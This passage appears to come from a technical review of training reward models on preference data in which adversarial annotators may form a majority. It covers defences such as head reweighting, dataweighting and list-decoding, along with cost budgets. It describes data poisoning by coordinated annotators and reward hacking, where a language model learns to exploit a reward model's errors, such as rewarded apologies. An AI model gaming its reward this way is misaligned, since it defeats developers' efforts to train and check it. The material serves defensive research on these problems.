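The experiment closest to choosing from a list is HyRe, short for hypothesis reweighting. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 small output layers, called heads, to a reward model with 2 billion parameters. Each head gives its own reward but shares the rest of the network, so the 100 heads add only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%, and a single pass through the network scores a response with all of them.

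Lee and colleagues trained every head on the same data, UltraFeedback, and added the output of a fixed random network to each head so that they wouldn't all learn the same reward. They then gave head k the weight

w_k ∝ exp(−L_k),

where L_k is the number of trusted pairs the head ranks wrongly. The final reward is the weighted average of the heads.

Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, so after five trusted pairs, a head with no mistakes counts 148 times as much as a head that got all five wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same weights if trusted labels are right 73% of the time, which is close to the 75% in the running example.

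On RewardBench, a collection of test sets for reward models, the original model was 88.4% accurate and an equal-weight average of the heads was 87.1% accurate. Reweighting the heads with one trusted pair per test set lowered the average's accuracy to 86.5%, but five pairs raised it to 88.5% and ten raised it to 89.7%. Lee and colleagues used the test data to find the best possible weights, which gave 93.1%, so ten pairs achieved less than half of the possible gain over equal weights.

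They also tested the heads on the two parts of HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged either helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Heads with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
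| Model fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

The model fine-tuned on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness. Reversing all its judgements would give 67.4% accuracy, well above the pretrained model's 52.2%. Comparisons made sincerely by one group can therefore act as reversed labels for another, probably because refusing a dangerous request is harmless but looks unhelpful. If a developer wants a harmlessness reward but most of the comparisons were made for helpfulness, then most of the data is corrupted.

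Reweighting for harmlessness reached 57.7%, compared with 73.3% for fine-tuning. Reweighting with trusted pairs can only favour existing heads, and apparently none of the 100 had learned a good harmlessness reward.

The loss used for reweighting has to be bounded. Suppose a head prefers the wrong response on one trusted pair by a reward gap of 10. Counting mistakes divides the head's weight by 2.7, but the logistic loss divides it by about 22,000, so one mislabelled pair could eliminate a good head. In a test on questions that a model should decline to answer, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy with ten trusted pairs, and the logistic loss gave 62.3%. With a single trusted pair, the logistic loss did slightly better.

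HyRe did no better than weighting its heads equally on four other datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that in these cases the data had changed in ways none of the heads covered, whereas HyRe works when people disagree about what they prefer.

The trusted pairs also need to resemble the target. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a trusted set with 10% mathematics pairs and 90% pairs from a test of whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Accuracy on mathematics was 98.9%, compared with 99.7% for a set made up entirely of mathematics pairs. When they reversed the proportions, accuracy on the harmless questions rose by only about 40% of the difference between having no relevant pairs and having only relevant ones.

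None of these experiments added corruption to the training data. If 70% of the labels were reversed, each head would learn the reversed reward, because each is trained to fit the whole dataset. Combining the heads with positive weights could not then recover the correct reward. A list-decoding algorithm is designed to avoid this by producing a separate candidate for each large group in the data.

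Some evidence suggests that heads can separate groups. When Lee and colleagues trained heads on labels from simulated people with conflicting rules, the average of the heads matched the consensus, while single heads came closer to individual people. But the simulated people did not coordinate, whereas adversaries could.

### Learning a weight for every comparison

A trusted set can also determine how much each untrusted comparison counts during training. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) call this dataweighting in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They start with equal weights and adjust them to lower the reward model's loss on the trusted pairs.

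The adjustment uses a metagradient, which measures how the loss on the trusted pairs would change if one comparison counted slightly more during training. It is easiest to calculate for a single training step of size s. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on comparison i, and G the gradient of the trusted loss after the step. Then

change in trusted loss per unit of extra weight on i = −s g_i·G.

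The algorithm gives a comparison more weight if training on it also improves the model on the trusted pairs, and less weight, possibly zero, if training on it makes the model worse on them. Suppose the model already rewards politeness too much. Training on the trusted pairs would reduce that reward, but training on the attacker's pairs, which always favour the politer response, would increase it. The algorithm therefore gives the attacker's pairs less weight.

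A comparison may help the model after one step of training but harm it later. Driss and colleagues therefore calculate the metagradient through longer stretches of training, typically 5–10% of a run, and update the weights after each stretch. They found that looking only a few steps ahead worked significantly worse.

Their main dataset was 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare responses from AI models. One trusted set contained 3,000 comparisons on expert-level prompts, and another contained 6,796 on science, mathematics and coding. They mostly trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

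When the science set was the target, dataweighting reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.578, while the best method that selected a subset of the comparisons reached 0.619. Training with equal weights gave about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 that a model gets by predicting a tie on every pair.

Trusted pairs can also serve as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues got the best results at every budget they tried by setting aside 250 trusted pairs to adjust the weights and training on the rest. This worked better than using all the trusted pairs for either purpose alone.

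To test dataweighting on corrupted data, they added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones, so the corrupted share was at most 50%. Without dataweighting, the flagged comparisons did the most harm when they made up a large share of the data. Dataweighting restored performance in almost all the mixtures, and the weights of the flagged comparisons fell during training.

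This is the most relevant test on reward models, but it is easier than the problem in the theory. Arena had already flagged these comparisons, and nothing suggests that they consistently followed a rival reward. If bots click at random, even a half-corrupted dataset favours the true reward. The trusted set was also large. It had 3,000 pairs, while the most corrupted mixture had only 10,000 human comparisons.

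Another experiment mixed 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. If all the AI labels count as corrupted, the corrupted share is 71%, but Gemini agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, so most labels in the mixture were probably right. With equal weights, the model trained on the mixture did worse than one trained on the human labels alone. With dataweighting, the model trained on the mixture did best.

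Driss and colleagues also proved a theorem about linear regression when about half the numerical answers are wrong. Among all subsets of a fixed size smaller than half the data, they choose the one whose fitted model does best on the trusted points. If the wrong answers are far enough off, the chosen subset is almost certain to be clean whenever a clean one exists. Like the exhaustive searches described earlier, this search would take far too long to run, and the theorem does not cover their practical algorithm.

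Data weighting can also overfit the trusted set. When only 3,000 trusted pairs were used to tune a separate weight for each of 155,577 comparisons, the first few updates lowered held-out loss and later ones raised it. The earlier rule that the number of trusted labels needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length helps little here, because the algorithm searches an enormous range of possible weightings.

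Driss and colleagues got similar results with a formula of only 4,609 adjustable parameters that calculates each weight from the text of the comparison. They also found that weights learned with the small model improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Earlier tests with severe corruption

Image and text classifiers have been trained on much more heavily corrupted data. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced gold loss correction, which uses trusted labels to estimate how often each true label turns into each wrong one.

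1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples. For each true label, average the probabilities it assigns to the possible untrusted labels. These averages are the estimated error rates.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the true label. Before comparing its predictions with the untrusted labels, use the error rates to convert them into predictions of those labels.

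Suppose 80% of labels are reversed and a model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. The conversion turns this into 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%, which is the share of labels that favour A in such a dataset. The model can therefore learn the right preference from mostly reversed labels if the error rates are correct.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested eleven levels of corruption, from 0% to 100%. One test used film reviews labelled positive or negative, with about 390 trusted reviews, or 5% of the data. Averaged over all levels of label reversal, the error was 24.9% with the correction, 50.2% without it and 45.4% when they trained on the trusted reviews alone.

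The method is less suited to comparisons because it assumes that an example's content essentially determines its true label. A trusted annotator who is right only 75% of the time breaks this assumption. If all pairs were like the running example and 80% of labels were reversed, step 2 would estimate that only 57.5% were reversed. The second model would then learn the right ranking but exaggerate the reward gaps.

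An adversary who lies on only some topics is a bigger problem. In the earlier pool where 80% of labels were wrong on half the topics and none were wrong on the rest, the correction would assume a 40% error rate on every topic, so the reward model would still learn the wrong preferences on the targeted topics.

A majority of wrong labels is also less harmful when there are many possible labels. Hendrycks and colleagues ran one image test with ten categories, using labels from a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time. Training on these labels without correction gave an error rate of 28.3%, and the correction, with 1% trusted data, reduced it only to 26.9%. The wrong labels were spread over nine categories, so the right one could still be the most common. When there are only two possible labels, all the errors fall on the same wrong one.

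*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights whole sources of data instead of individual labels. For each source, the method looks for the classifier whose error rates on that source and on a trusted reference set differ the most. A large difference means the source follows a different pattern from the reference set, so it gets little weight. The method also spreads weight over many sources, because relying on a few would waste good data.

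In one experiment, researchers divided a set of animal images into 59 sources and one reference set, each with 500 images, and corrupted varying numbers of the sources, up to all 59. With 50 corrupted, their method was clearly better than training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 tests, and clearly worse in none. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the reference set alone. Methods based on medians failed once more than half the sources were corrupted.

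The experiments used linear classifiers on fixed features from a neural network, which are similar to the linear reward models in the theory, and an annotator's batch could serve as a source. But 500 reference images were enough to train a reasonable classifier with 100 features, and a reward model with thousands of features would need far more trusted comparisons. The corruption included shuffled labels and blurred images, but no sources that agreed with the reference set on everything except one topic. The method would probably trust such a source, because error rates on it and on the reference set would differ little.

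*CleanRM* later applied gold loss correction to reward models, but let the error rates vary between responses. It estimates these rates by making the corrected labels match the trusted labels of similar responses. With 5% clean data, it explained 48% of the variation in the clean UltraFeedback labels, compared with 42% for standard gold loss correction and 38% with no correction. It used ratings of single responses instead of comparisons.

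The table shows how corrupted the data were in each set of experiments.

| Work | What it trained | Trusted data | Largest corrupted share | Type of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reward models | 1–10 pairs per RewardBench test set | None added | Ordinary errors in AI labels |
| Driss and colleagues | Reward models | 3,000 pairs | 50% | Flagged bot and adversarial activity |
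| *CleanRM* | Reward models | 5% of the data | 20% in its tests of different noise levels | Random reversals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Classifiers | 5–25% in the main tests | 100% | Random reversals and other label errors |
| Konstantinov and Lampert | Linear classifiers | 500 images | All 59 sources | Wrong labels and damaged images or features |

An arXiv search in December 2026 found no test of list-decodable learning on a neural reward model with an adversarial majority, although such a test could exist under another name. The closest match was Zeng and Shen's theory, which is about classifiers. Hosseini and colleagues simulated adversarial majorities for TriTrust-PBRL, but their method returns one reward instead of a list.

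*Crowd-PrefRL* relies on a majority that agrees, and it has the same sign ambiguity as TriTrust-PBRL. It weights users by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their answers, which is the main pattern in how those answers vary together. Reversing the sign of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one.

### When the language model moves beyond the trusted pairs

Even a reward model that does well on every trusted pair can fail when a developer uses it to train a language model. The trusted pairs come from the original set of responses, but training changes the responses the language model produces. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of response, the language model will learn to produce more of it. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

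*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose that in 1% of ordinary pairs only one response apologises. A set of 144 trusted comparisons would include one or two such pairs, so misjudging them all would lower the reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the language model then learned to apologise in half its responses, the reward model could be wrong on half of all pairs.

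An adversary could target such a rare feature. Asking about pairs on which the candidates disagree would reveal the problem only if another candidate judged apologies correctly and the developer's pairs included some apologies.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model that can't represent human judgement exactly will fit best where it has the most data. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best fit for the original responses may therefore be a poor fit for the responses that training produces. A 2026 statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise warns that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour on these new responses.

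An ensemble of reward models is a partial remedy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) generates responses and rejects some of them, so that the rest are distributed as if they came from a language model trained against the worst-case reward over an ensemble, without training that model. A response that exploits an error in one reward model gains little, because another will give it a low score.

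The developer has to remove the adversary's candidates before using this approach. If the list contains both a reward r and its reverse, −r, the lower of the two is always −|r|, which is highest when r is zero. The method would then favour responses that both candidates score near zero.

Ensembles also can't correct errors that all their members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J models as

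σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With ten models and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², about the same as averaging two independent models. Adding more models can never bring it below 0.5σ².

The remaining error matters more when a developer searches harder for high-scoring responses. If the developer generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the response's true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance above, assuming Gaussian errors and no constant bias. For K = 64, the bound is 2.9σ with one model, 2.1σ with ten correlated models and 0.9σ with ten independent ones.

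Corrupted training data can give every model in an ensemble the same errors. HyRe's heads, for example, learn from the same comparisons and share almost all of one network. Afrin and Shihab proved that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates apologies by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if apologies really were that good, so agreement within the ensemble is no evidence that the reward is right.

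Detecting an error that the models share requires outside judgements of quality, and measuring it requires more than one trusted judge. With only one, any random error by the judge changes every model's apparent error by the same amount, so it looks like a shared error. With two independent judges, a developer can calculate the models' errors relative to each judge and take the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the judges' own errors on average.

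Over-optimisation doesn't always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on tasks with known answers, using another model's judgements as the reward. It checked all 25,600 responses from each training run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward. But the runs were short, and most preference tasks have no answer key. *CleanRM* limited its language-model training to 20 updates to avoid over-optimisation.

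A developer without an answer key can save some of the trusted labeling until training is under way, then use it to label pairs of the language model's latest responses. If the reward model agrees with these labels much less often than it did with the original ones, the developer should stop training. A developer who has kept the other candidate reward models can also use the new labels to choose among them again.

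## A worked budget of samples, trusted labels and computation

Suppose a developer wants to learn a linear reward on d = 50 fixed features from a dataset that records who gave each comparison. Each annotator gave n = 100 comparisons, and a fifth of the annotators are honest (α = 0.2). Honest annotators and trusted raters both pick the better response 75% of the time. The estimates below ignore constants and logarithms, so they indicate only the rough size of each requirement.

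### A project with 50 features

The developer averages yx over each annotator's comparisons and runs a list-decoding algorithm for means on these averages. This takes about d/α = 250 annotators, who supply 25,000 comparisons in total. The algorithm returns a list of about five candidates, and the best is within 1/√(αn) ≈ 0.22 of the honest average.

The method needs little computation. Averaging takes 25,000 × 50 = 1.25 million multiplications. With m annotators, the algorithm in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* then takes about md/α + 1/α⁶ = 78,000 steps.

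Contests between the five candidates take at most 144 trusted labels if one candidate is exactly right. But with 75% accurate annotators, an error of 0.22 allows the best candidate to misrank up to 19% of pairs. Suppose it misranks 19%, its mistakes are spread evenly, and it disagrees with each other candidate on half of all pairs. Trusted labels then agree with it on 0.81 × 0.75 + 0.19 × 0.25 = 65.5% of the disputed pairs. Each contest takes 92 labels instead of 36, so the four contests take 368 in total.

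The alternative is to ignore the crowd and average yx over N trusted comparisons, which gives an error of about √(d/N). To match the crowd's 0.22, the developer needs

N = dαn = 1,000 trusted labels.

The crowd therefore saves between about 630 and 860 trusted labels. This saving could disappear once constants are included. If the list's real error were twice what the formula gives, 250 trusted labels would match it, fewer than the 368 needed for selection.

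### A project with 2,000 features

With d = 2,000, learning from trusted labels alone takes 40,000 labels. Building the list takes 10,000 annotators and a million comparisons, but selecting from it still takes only 144 to 368 trusted labels, because the length of the list doesn't depend on the number of features. Even if the list's error were twice as large, matching it with trusted labels alone would take 10,000.

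*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for a large preference dataset. At that rate, 368 labels take about a day and 40,000 take 13 to 20 weeks.

The choice of algorithm also matters more at this size. In the worst case, the 2020 multi-filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes about 5 × 10¹² steps and the nearly-PCA algorithm about 10⁸. At a billion steps per second, the multi-filter would take about 83 minutes and the nearly-PCA algorithm about a tenth of a second.

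### When untrusted comparisons are worth using

Let c_t be the price of a trusted label, c_u the price of an untrusted one, and s the number of trusted labels that selection takes. Using the crowd is cheaper when

c_t dαn > c_u dn/α + c_t s.

If the developer already has the untrusted comparisons, c_u is zero and the rule becomes dαn > s. With α = 0.2, n = 100 and s = 368, the untrusted comparisons are worth using when there are more than about 18 features.

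A lower α makes the crowd less useful, because the list is longer and its best candidate is less accurate. With 50 features and α = 0.1, selecting from ten candidates takes 378 labels even if one is exactly right, while 500 trusted labels alone would match the list's accuracy. At α = 0.05, selecting from 20 candidates through contests takes 912 labels, while 250 trusted labels alone would match the list's accuracy. With 2,000 features and α = 0.05, matching it without the crowd would take 10,000 trusted labels, so the crowd is still worth using.

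If the developer has to buy the untrusted comparisons, the price ratio matters most. Ignoring selection, d and n cancel, and the crowd is cheaper only when

c_t/c_u > 1/α².

At α = 0.2, a trusted label must therefore cost more than 25 times as much as an untrusted one. One factor of 1/α arises because only a fifth of the comparisons are honest, and the other because the developer doesn't know which fifth. If the developer knew which 50 annotators in the first project were honest, their 5,000 comparisons would give an error of 0.1 instead of 0.22.

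Real price ratios may be well below 25. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each human-annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, a sevenfold range. Its example budget assumes $0.50 for a human-verified label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic curation.

With 2,000 features and trusted labels at $0.50 each, the trusted-only approach costs $20,000. A million untrusted comparisons cost $50,000 at $0.05 each or $10,000 at $0.01 each, plus up to $184 for selection. The calculation applies to AI labels at these prices only if they come from many separate annotators, because one model's labels are either all honest or all corrupted. A developer who expects 80% corruption should therefore rarely pay for new untrusted comparisons, but can benefit from ones it already has.

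Practical projects with neural reward models use far more than a few hundred trusted labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests about 100,000 carefully selected human-verified pairs. In its experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset improved results almost not at all, whereas adding pairs filtered or corrected with the help of human-verified data improved them steadily.

### Other bounds at the same honest fraction

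The table uses α = 0.2 and d = 50, with every omitted constant set to 1, including those in exponents. In all but the last two rows, trusted labels are comparisons that are correct 75% of the time, and one candidate is exactly right. The lower figure for batch regression applies if the developer can always find pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly.

| Problem | Untrusted samples | Trusted labels | Running time | List length |
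|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in batches, as above | 25,000 from 250 annotators | 144 | About 10⁶ steps | 5 |
| Regression in batches (Das and colleagues) | 31,250 from 6,250 annotators | 280–6,039 | Polynomial | Up to 100 |
| Pooled regression (Karmalkar and colleagues) | 10^1,499 | 144 | 10^936,695 steps | 5 |
| Pooled regression by exhaustive search (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | 6,250 | 144 | Impractical | 5 |
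| Crowdsourced ratings with β = ε = 0.1 (Steinhardt and colleagues) | 12.5 million per rater | 1,000 ratings | Polynomial | One set of items |
| High-accuracy Gaussian means with ε = 0.5 (Chen and colleagues) | 10^13,700 | 41 data points | At least 10^13,700 steps | 32,000 |

For comparisons in batches, lower bounds support the number of annotators, the length of the list and the error, but only in the general case of estimating means with bounded covariance. Averages of 100 comparisons are close to Gaussian, and for Gaussian data an error of about √(log(1/α)/n) ≈ 0.13 is possible. Matching that error would take about 3,100 trusted labels instead of 1,000, which makes the crowd more valuable. But an algorithm that Chen and colleagues cite for the Gaussian case needs d^(O(log(1/α))) data points. If the constant in the exponent is 1, that means about 540 annotators for 50 features and 200,000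 for 2,000 features.

The batch regression figures assume five answers per annotator, which gives an error of about σ, the noise in one answer. To guarantee an error of 0.22σ, the theorem of Das and colleagues requires 100 answers from each annotator and about dn² = 500,000 honest annotators. This is an upper bound, and far less data might be enough in practice.

The newer algorithm in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* doesn't help at this α. With moments up to order 14, it needs about 195 answers from each annotator, while the algorithm from Das and colleagues needs five.

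The huge numbers for pooled regression are upper bounds, with an exponent of 1/α⁴ = 625 for the number of records. The statistical query lower bound, with its constant also set to 1, is only about 6,300 records, almost the same number as exhaustive search needs.

The figure of 12.5 million crowdsourced ratings per rater is also an upper bound. It exceeds the number of items in most collections, so each rater would have to rate every item. The lower bound for the manager's 1,000 ratings doesn't apply here, because α is larger than β.

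A lower bound supports the claim that a high-accuracy list must be long, but the length depends heavily on an unknown constant in the exponent. Halving the constant shortens the list from 32,000 candidates to about 180, and doubling it lengthens the list to about a billion. Each of the 41 trusted data points is a whole vector, so in the batch setting it would be the average of one trusted annotator's 100 comparisons.

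### Training and storing neural candidates

With neural reward models, each extra candidate can require another training run. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, reports about 1.5 hours per run on one H100, a data-centre GPU. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a human-annotated dataset, reports 24 hours on eight H100s for its English reward model. Training five candidates would take 7.5 GPU-hours in the first case and 960 in the second, or about $23 and $2,900 if a GPU-hour costs $3.

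Training a language model with the reward model takes much more computation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it took 900 hours on one of the same machines. Five reward models would take 120 hours to train, but training a language model with each of them would take 4,500. The developer should therefore choose one reward model before training the language model.

Memory can also be a problem. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so five copies would fill an H100's 80 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by sharing one fixed network among the candidates and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each. The shared network then accounts for most of the memory (*Soft Specialists*, 2026).

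*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared 16 adapters on one network with 16 separate networks. The adapters used about 14 times fewer parameters. When making predictions, they used about 9 times less memory and were more than five times faster. Training time was similar.

Separate output heads take even less computation. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), another version of the HyRe paper, reports that 100 heads increased total time and memory by less than 1%. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of heads from 5 to 25.

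The saving has a drawback when the data are corrupted. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found that adapters performed poorly on a network that had never been trained to predict rewards. The developer therefore has to train the shared network on comparisons first. If most of those comparisons are corrupted, every candidate may inherit the same errors.

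*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) trains a list of whole models directly. It uses federated learning, in which many clients keep their own data and send model updates to a server. In each round, the server picks a model from the list and a client at random, and adds the client's updated version of the model to the list. Each client then votes for the model that best fits its own data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

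At α = 0.2, the list needs at least five models. In the proof, a round is certain to count as progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens one time in 25. The bound therefore requires about 25 times as many rounds as training with honest clients alone. The theorem covers only strongly convex losses, but the method also withstood attacks in image-classification experiments with neural networks where most clients were malicious.

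Annotators could replace clients, but their votes would be unreliable. With five models on the list, the proof requires each honest client's loss estimates to be accurate with a probability above 97%. An annotator with 100 comparisons can measure a model's accuracy only with a standard error of about four percentage points.

### Measured running times

Most papers on list-decoding give formulas for running time, but Dmitriev and colleagues also timed their code. They used 10,000 synthetic data points with 100 features, and the smallest group to recover made up 2% of the data. One experiment took about five minutes on a cluster with 128 processor cores, and list-decoding was the slowest step. They ran each setting 100 times, so producing a single list may take much less than five minutes.

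The 2,000-feature project has the same number of data points, one per annotator, but 20 times as many features. If running time grows in proportion to the number of features, the same experiment would take about 100 minutes.

The budget must also cover tuning the code, which has seven parameters. Dmitriev and colleagues compared about 250 combinations of settings. They could measure the error of each list because they had generated the data and knew the true means. A developer with real comparisons would have to tune the code on simulated annotators or use some of the trusted labels.
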